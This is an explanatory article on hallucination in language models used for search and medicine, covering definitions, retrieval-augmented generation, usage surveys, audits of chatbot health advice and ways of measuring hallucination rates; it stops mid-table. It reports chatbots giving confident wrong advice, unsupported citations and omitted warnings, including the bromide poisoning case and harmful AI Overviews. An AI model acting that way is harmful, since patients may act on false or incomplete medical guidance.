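# Hallucination in language models used for search and medicine: failure modes and evaluation

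## What hallucination means, and how search-connected and medical models work

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or has no support in the material the model was supposed to draw on. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It builds an answer by predicting one short piece of text after another. A likely continuation is often correct, but it can also be a plausible drug dose that is wrong or a neatly formatted reference to an article that does not exist.

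Such errors occur wherever people use language models. Search and medicine deserve separate treatment because people use models in these areas to get facts they intend to act on. The two also overlap, since patients ask health questions using chatbots that search the web, and clinicians use products that search medical journals to answer their own.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if that part was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the term spread to anything fluent and factually wrong.

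The older and newer senses can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might accept it as correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify what it treats as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An evaluator can then break the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement, and mark each one true, false or unknown. The answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false, but unknown claims alone do not make it one.

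Medical researchers sometimes define hallucination more broadly. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". That definition could include a true sentence that leaves the wrong impression, and applying it requires judging who would be misled.

### Factuality and groundedness

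Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Groundedness is whether the source given for it supports it, even if the statement is false. The table shows four hypothetical answers to the question of how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) a healthy adult can take in a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams.

| Type of answer | Passage supplied to the model | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | A drug label with a limit of 4 grams in 24 hours | 4 grams, citing the label |
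| True but unsupported | A page on treating fever that gives no daily limit | 4 grams, citing the fever page |
| False but supported | A web page with a misprinted limit of 8 grams | 8 grams, citing the web page |
| False and unsupported | A drug label with a limit of 4 grams in 24 hours | 8 grams, citing the label |

A study of factuality would mark both 8-gram answers wrong. A study of groundedness would fail the answer that cites the fever page and the one that misreports the label, but it would pass the answer that repeats the misprint. Each study would report two hallucinations in four answers, but only the misreported label would appear in both counts. The misprint is as dangerous to a patient as the misreported label. The fever-page answer does no harm this time, but its figure came from the model's training, and the citation would have looked just as reassuring if the figure had been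 wrong.

Citations can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist, or the answer gets details such as its authors or journal wrong. In a content failure, the source exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. Both unsupported answers in the table are content failures. A reader can catch an invented source by searching for it, but has to read the source to catch a content failure.

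A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers should distinguish abstentions from hallucinations, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that the distinction should be made, and four said they had made it in their own work. Failing to make it also affects training, since a test that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer rewards guessing.

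"Hallucination" remains the usual general term, though some researchers object to it. Kim, Gal and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", while others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive.

### Errors of commission and omission

Medical advice can also do harm through what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) builds a test of medical advice from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It separates errors of commission, where the advice recommends an inappropriate action, from errors of omission, where it fails to recommend an appropriate one.

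Their test lists actions such as ordering a urine test, with a culture if needed, and starting a five-day course of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Recommending nitrofurantoin to a patient with severe kidney disease, for whom it is unsuitable, would be an error of commission. If a patient needed the urine test and the answer didn't mention it, that would be an error of omission.

Most definitions of hallucination do not cover omissions, because an omission contains no false claim. Someone who checks each claim will pass an answer that is entirely true but leaves out the urgent step. Wu and colleagues therefore measure both precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that the answer includes. Both scores give more weight to errors that could do more harm.

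### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Without outside sources, a model can answer only from what it learned in training, which ends at some date while medical knowledge keeps changing. Kim, Gal and colleagues propose asking the same question in about ten wordings to test whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge. If any wording produces the right answer, the model has the information and a better prompt may be enough. If none does, the model probably lacks the information or can't access it, and is likely to need retraining or an outside source.

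In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches passages from a search engine or document store, and the model then writes its answer from them. A hospital might use RAG to get answers based on its own library of treatment guidelines. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. A separate embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together, so the vector for a passage about a "heart attack" should be near the vector for one about "myocardial infarction", even though the two phrases share no words.

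When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the system looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, it is

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors are long, but vectors of two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question is whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen, and its vector is (0.8, 0.6). A passage on combining the two drugs, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A passage on warfarin doses, at (1, 0), scores 0.80, and one on sprained ankles, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. A system set to fetch two passages returns the two about warfarin.

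The score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the query, not whether the passage is true or current, so a withdrawn guideline can score as high as its replacement. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is better at matching exact drug names and codes, and use another model to re-rank the results.

The system then puts the chosen passages, usually numbered, in the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model generates both the answer and the citations by predicting text. The basic method doesn't check that a cited passage supports the sentence citing it, though some products add this check afterwards.

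A model can also give a wrong answer when the search returns a good passage. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model follows the false premise in the question instead of the document, and answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also observed that retrieval can help less when a model cannot easily reconcile the retrieved text with what it learned in training. Splitting, searching, ranking and writing can each fail separately, and researchers have measured failures at every step.

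### Searching in several rounds

The system described so far searches a preselected collection once. Many chatbots now search the open web repeatedly, and companies often sell longer versions of this process as "deep research". The model writes a search query, opens some of the results and uses their contents to write the next query. It may repeat this dozens of times before drafting a report.

This helps with questions that no single passage answers. A model asked whether a new drug suits a patient with kidney disease can find the main trial, detect that it excluded such patients, and search for a smaller study that included them. But an early error can spread. If the model misreads the trial, its later queries rest on that misreading, and the pages they return may appear to confirm it. The collection is also uncurated, so the results can include both a journal article and a supplement seller's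 blog.

This requires a broader definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe a shift towards judging a model's actions, as well as its final text, against its instructions, its earlier steps and what it has observed. Under that view, a model that reports the findings of a page it tried and failed to open has hallucinated, even if the findings are correct.

### Medical uses and their scale

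The most common medical use is answering patients. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. This is the company's own count, and it includes questions about insurance and healthy habits as well as symptoms.

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of American adults had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter had tried to find out what was causing symptoms, 22% had looked up treatments and 20% had asked for help with lab results. Chatbots helped 15% decide whether to see a doctor, so some of these answers never reach anyone with medical training.

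Regular use is less common but growing fast. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of American adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Clinicians ask for advice too, often through a clinical RAG tool, which answers from retrieved medical literature or guidelines. The largest body of usage data comes from one such tool, OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for doctors, summarises a study that the medical journal JAMA published in October 2026. The study covered 271 million questions from more than 950,000 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, and monthly users rose to more than 703,000. A third of the questions were about treatment and 14% were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% were outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. Three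 of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure accuracy.

Clinicians may also develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Wu and colleagues point out that high accuracy can make this worse, since users have little reason to look closely at a tool that is nearly always right.

The best recent figures on doctors' use of AI more broadly come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Both figures cover every kind of AI, not just language models.

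| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The remaining medical use is paperwork, which makes up much of that list. An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the visit note from the transcript. Other systems condense a long chart into a page for a doctor who has never met the patient. The model's source is the recording or the chart, so the natural test is groundedness. A symptom in the note that the patient never mentioned is a hallucination, however common it is in people with the same disease. Kim, Jeong and colleagues show a model that, working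 from a published case record, wrongly reported an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings. Omissions count as well, since a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can contain nothing false. A clinician is supposed to read and correct the draft before signing it, and the signed note then becomes part of the record that later clinicians and models will use.

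## Why a false answer does more harm in search and in medicine

The harm that false answers cause depends on how many answers a system gives, how many contain a serious error, how often people act on those errors and how badly they suffer as a result. Multiplying the four gives a rough estimate:

expected harm = *N* × *e* × *a* × *s*

*N* is the number of answers, *e* is the share with a serious error, *a* is the share of those wrong answers that someone acts on, and *s* is the average severity of the consequences, in a unit such as days of illness. A published hallucination rate measures only *e*, and often counts trivial errors too.

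The numbers in this table are invented, and it leaves out severity.

| Scenario | Answers | Seriously wrong | Wrong answers that people act on | People who act on a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 2% | 30% | 6,000 |
| Error rate halves | 1,000,000 | 1% | 30% | 3,000 |
| Error rate halves and trust doubles | 1,000,000 | 1% | 60% | 6,000 |
| Error rate halves, trust and use both double | 2,000,000 | 1% | 60% | 12,000 |

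Halving the error rate can therefore leave as many people misled as before, or more. A falling error rate can also raise *a*. Developers are likely to fix the obvious errors first, so the ones that remain may be harder for a reader to spot.

### What search changes

A search engine can show a language model's answer to people who didn't ask for one, whereas people who open a chatbot have chosen to ask a model. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in each of seven countries. Google showed an AI-written answer for 51% of health queries, compared with 5% of shopping queries and 1% of queries that mentioned Covid. It also showed one for 49% of queries phrased as questions, but only 16% of those phrased as statements.

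Google calls these answers AI Overviews and places them above the ordinary links, and many readers go no further than the overview. According to a post on BMJ's blogs, AI summaries cut visits to websites by 40–60%. That figure comes from press coverage of news sites, and the drop for health pages may be different.

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own into a website. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the site added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant pages. Others got citations taken at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page on car insurance. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

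People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The site searched for the relevant pages after GPT-4 had finished writing, so the answers were not based on those pages either.

Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. When people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A glance at the address may have cancelled the gain in trust from citations, although people who were already sceptical may also have been more likely to look.

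Li and Aral ran a larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults and real AI Overviews on nine topics. References raised trust, even when they were invented or broken, and by as much as valid ones did. Ding and colleagues did find a difference between valid and random citations, perhaps because the random ones pointed to visibly unrelated pages, while an invented reference can look like a real one.

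In the same experiment, people trusted the same text less when it was labeled as AI-generated. References had a significant effect on only three of the nine topics: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs. They had no significant effect on the two health topics, universal healthcare and how often adults need vaccines, and only the vaccine question resembles something a patient would ask. The evidence that references raise trust is therefore good in general but limited for medical advice.

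Li and Aral also coloured the parts of an answer in which the model had low confidence. This reduced trust, including on both health topics. Trust also fell when they coloured both low- and high-confidence passages, so the colours seem to have made readers warier of the whole answer, not just its weak parts.

Good writing is also a poor guide to which statements to trust. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes a test of four early AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), in versions that are now long out of date. The statements that seemed most fluent and useful were less likely to be supported by their citations, while clumsy ones often stayed closer to their sources.

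### What medicine changes

People soon notice many wrong answers. A traveller given the wrong platform number, for example, finds out at the station. Patients get much weaker feedback on medical advice, because many minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does. Bad advice can then seem to have worked, and the patient may trust the same source when the next illness is serious.

Patients also often lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Advice that is correct for most people can be wrong for a particular patient, such as recommending an antibiotic that is unsuitable for someone with severe kidney disease. A patient who doesn't know that kidney function matters has no reason to mention it to the chatbot or to check whether the answer accounts for it.

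The damage can also be permanent. A buyer can return a badly chosen laptop, but someone who goes to sleep instead of seeking treatment for a bleed around the brain may never be able to correct the mistake. A small error rate can therefore matter a great deal if the errors occur in emergencies, and an average over all medical questions can hide those errors.

### When no clinician stands in between

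In a hospital, a clinician can catch a model's error before it reaches the patient, although automation bias weakens that check. People who ask a chatbot at home have only their own judgement, and if they come to harm, the cause may never be identified. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that no record of such harm exists outside the company's platform, that users have no channel for reporting it and that independent researchers cannot measure it. Most known cases are ones that happened to reach a doctor or a journalist.

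*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best documented case, a poisoning. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. A blood test showed high chloride, but the reading was false because the usual test can mistake bromide for chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

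As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what answer he received. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the response included bromide. It also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

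The man recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors think the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the statement may have been true, and the error was leaving out a warning not to eat bromide. The man's own background and habits also contributed. He had studied nutrition at college, saw his diet as a personal experiment and already ate so restrictively that he lacked several vitamins. The case shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to a severe injury, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

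OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, the terms state that the company's products are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Newer models seem to handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), Illingworth informally tested four chatbots with that question and five common health questions. None repeated the bromide error, but Illingworth was still concerned about what the answers left out.

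AI Overviews reach far more people than any one conversation. For an investigation published in January 2026, The Guardian ran a range of health searches and asked health organisations to review the summaries. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal, Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. The mental health charity Mind described some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders as "very dangerous advice".

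Another summary listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A woman who believed this might ignore symptoms after a normal result. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) also reports that when the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, repeated the same search, it got different summaries drawn from different sources. Errors that appear only some of the time are harder to report and for Google to reproduce.

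Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google has long displayed above its results. This comparison does not show how accurate either feature is on medical questions. Google later turned off AI Overviews for certain medical searches, as Stuff (2026) reported.

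The investigation established that dangerous summaries reached ordinary users. It did not estimate how common they were, because a collection of bad examples doesn't show how many summaries there were in total. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also refers to experts' warnings that the errors could worsen outcomes or increase deaths.

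### How often consumer chatbots give bad health advice

Audits can measure how often chatbots give false answers, because researchers put a fixed list of questions to several chatbots and grade every answer. One of the most widely reported audits was published in BMJ Open in April 2026. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. Each chatbot answered 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts rated the answers.

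HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm. Answers were best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports that open-ended questions produced about four in five of the highly problematic answers (40). The chatbots wrote confidently and with few caveats, at a reading level suited to college graduates. They refused to answer only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

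Reports differ on how badly Grok, the worst performer, did. BMJ Group describes 58% of its answers as highly problematic, while The New Daily (2026) gives 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree. The New Daily's version is more plausible. BMJ Group's would give Grok 29 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five chatbots did not differ significantly in quality.

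The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have inflated the rates. Two other audits give some idea of how much the questions and models affect the results. In one, Draelos and colleagues used questions from patients seeking medical advice, and *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises their results. The other, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, put 11 questions about a wrist ligament injury to each of four newer chatbots.

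| Questions | Chatbots | Answers with a problem | Answers in the most serious category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics prone to misinformation, worded to provoke errors | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, as of February 2025 | 49.6% problematic | 19.6% highly problematic |
| Patients' requests for medical advice | GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Llama | 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama) problematic | 5% (Claude) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe |
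| One wrist injury | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity | 18.2% inaccurate or misleading | None potentially harmful |

Each audit in the table used its own questions and its own definition of a bad answer, so the table does not show steady improvement. In the wrist study, Copilot and Gemini each gave four of the eight faulty answers, but 11 questions per chatbot are too few to rank the chatbots. Newer models have replaced those in the first two rows, so the rates there should not be read as estimates for current products. The share of wrong answers in everyday use also depends on what people ask, which no fixed list of questions captures.

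### What people do with the advice

The harm from a false answer depends on what the reader does next, but audits grade only the text. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

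Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose how to respond and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Command R+ searched the web before it answered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

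When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The table shows where part of this drop occurred.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right response when given the full scenario |
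|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

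The remaining loss occurred when a model named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of their final answer, which happened often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Their answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions, which is direct evidence that lay users struggle to tell good medical advice from bad. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

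Some of the models' own errors were dangerous. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The study complicates the link between error and injury. When *a* is low, users' reluctance to follow advice protects them from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice. Making users more trusting would help only if they came to trust the right suggestions.

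Newer models have replaced all three that the study tested, and they may ask better questions or give clearer explanations. Bean and colleagues caution that higher test scores alone would not show this. In their study, a model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. Language models simulating patients also did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The participants were not ill, however. Real patients would have to contend with fear and pain, but would also have a stronger reason to pay attention.

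### What people would otherwise have done

A chatbot's error adds to the total harm only if the person would have fared better with what they would have read or done instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people use a chatbot and act on its serious errors 6,000 times. If ordinary web pages would have given them seriously wrong information 3% of the time and they had acted on a quarter of it, they would have been misled 7,500 times, and the chatbot would be the safer choice. If the pages were wrong only 1% of the time and people acted on 30% of the errors, they would have been misled 3,000 times, and the chatbot would have doubled the harm.

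In Bean and colleagues' study, most of the control group relied on web searches or what they already knew. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users did, with no statistically significant difference, so on this measure the 2024 chatbots did not make people's decisions worse. But only 43% of choices across all four groups were correct, and people tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was.

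The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and it was also more likely to name the most serious conditions. For people with internet access and time to search, then, those chatbots offered no advantage on average and were worse for recognising what might be wrong.

Menczer acknowledges that AI systems can explain medical information in plain language at any hour and can help people who face language or literacy barriers. Someone who cannot afford a doctor or find a readable health website in their own language might benefit from a chatbot even if it does no better than a web search in English. A chatbot's refusal to answer can also do harm if the person then does nothing about a serious symptom.

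Wrong advice can still lead to a good outcome. A doctor in training at Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient to whom a chatbot gave a dramatic and unsuitable recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The advice led the patient to look at the result and ask a doctor about it, who could put it in context. By contrast, the man who replaced his salt with bromide reached a doctor only after three months, when he was already psychotic.

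## How hallucination rates are measured

A hallucination rate is a number of errors divided by a number of opportunities to make one. Researchers count both in different ways, so two published rates for the same model can differ several-fold even if neither contains a mistake. Most evaluations take some or all of these steps:

1. Choose the questions. Some researchers collect them from real users, and others write them to provoke errors.
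2. Collect the answers. Researchers often ask each question once in a new session, although some benchmarks, such as HalluHard, use longer conversations.
3. Split each answer into claims. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, so take paracetamol" contains a claim about risk and a recommendation.
4. Find evidence for each claim. For factuality, this might be a current guideline. For groundedness, it is the passage that the model received or cited, as in SourceCheckup, a system for checking medical citations.
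5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
6. Divide the errors by the number of claims, answers or questions.

Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026) took most of these steps in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*. Acute pancreatitis is a sudden inflammation of the pancreas that can cause organ failure. The researchers wrote 24 questions, drawing equally on Google Trends, the Chinese question site Baidu Zhidao, Chinese guidelines and international guidelines. This mix ensured that the questions covered rare but urgent topics, such as signs that a patient is getting worse.

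In April 2026, the researchers put each question once to five chatbots. They removed the chatbots' names from the answers, and two gastroenterologists graded each answer independently, with a third settling disagreements. Writing style might still have revealed which chatbot wrote an answer, so the researchers later asked the two graders to guess the source of 20 answers. The graders were right in 11 of their 40 combined guesses, not significantly more than the eight expected by chance.

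The doctors found a hallucination in 16 of the 120 answers, or 13.3%. Their broad definition covered invented claims, unjustified certainty, appeals to unverifiable evidence, and advice that departed from guidelines but sounded reliable. They also graded whole answers rather than individual claims. If each answer had contained 12 claims, and each faulty answer only one bad claim, the claim-level rate would have been 1.1%.

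### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong, while an answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If each claim has the same probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of answers with an error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

where *k* is the number of claims in each answer. The table uses a claim-level error rate of 5%.

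| Claims per answer | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 30 | 79% |

If errors were independent, a model that gets 95% of its claims right would make an error in nearly half of its 12-claim answers. Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two drugs is likely to get the dose, the side effects and the interactions wrong together. If 100 answers of 12 claims each contain 60 wrong claims, the claim-level error rate is 5%, but the number of answers with an error can range from five, if the errors fill whole answers, to 60, if each error falls in a different answer. A reader therefore cannot work out one rate from the other without knowing how the errors cluster.

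An answer-level rate is closer to what a patient experiences, because one wrong dose can spoil an otherwise accurate answer. But it penalises long answers, which have more chances to go wrong. A model can lower its claim-level rate by padding its answers. If one of an answer's five claims is wrong, the rate is 20%, and adding 15 true but useless claims cuts it to 5%. Both rates count a wrong publication year the same as a wrong dose unless researchers weight errors by harm, as Wu and colleagues did.

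The hallucination rate also depends on how researchers count claims that the available sources neither confirm nor refute. Suppose a checker finds 80 true claims, five false ones and 15 unsettled ones. The rate is 5% if only false claims count as errors, 20% if unsettled claims count too, and 5.9% if the researchers leave out the unsettled claims. A groundedness study would normally count unsettled claims as errors, because the source does not support them.

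### Wrong answers per 100 questions

AA-Omniscience is a widely quoted test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. A software agent writes the questions from reliable texts, and people then review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The topics include health, law, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools. The results therefore measure what a model can recall, not how it performs with a search engine.

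Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Multiplying this rate by the percentage of all questions that the model did not answer correctly gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

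The table does this for three of Anthropic's models. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers 12% of the time, calculated as its accuracy of 79% minus its net score of 67, because the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. All three ran at high-effort settings.

| Model | Version of the test | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Partly right or not attempted per 100 |
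|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4 | 63.6% | 22.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2 | 72.6% | 23.8 | 9.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | about 57% | about 12 | about 9 |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher than Fable 5's, but it gave only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave about two more right answers, so the net scores were equal. Fable 5.2 made about half as many errors as Fable 5.1, even though version 1.1 of the benchmark had dropped questions that most models could answer.

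This rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the last 10. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 10 questions it declined, it has 90 right and still has 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 100%.

The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, which means it gives at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

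Journalists have misread the figure too. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, explains the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition the two shares could not total more than 100%, but they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

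Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard that measures hallucination in summaries. It gives each model a set of documents to summarise, and a classifier it trained for this purpose checks each summary against its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the document does not support.

Vectara tests groundedness, and AA-Omniscience tests factuality. A model can have a low hallucination rate on the first and a high rate on the second, because copying a trial result accurately from a page is easier than remembering it. Neither test measures whether a chatbot that searches the web can find the right page, which someone choosing one also needs to know.

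### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this is one reason hallucinations persist, because developers train and choose models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

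They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *c*. A model with probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make a confidence threshold *t* the break-even point, the tester sets *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

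*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a confidence threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% confidence, the expected score is −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

The table applies three penalties to two invented models that answer the same 100 questions.

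| | Model that always guesses | Model that abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 35 |
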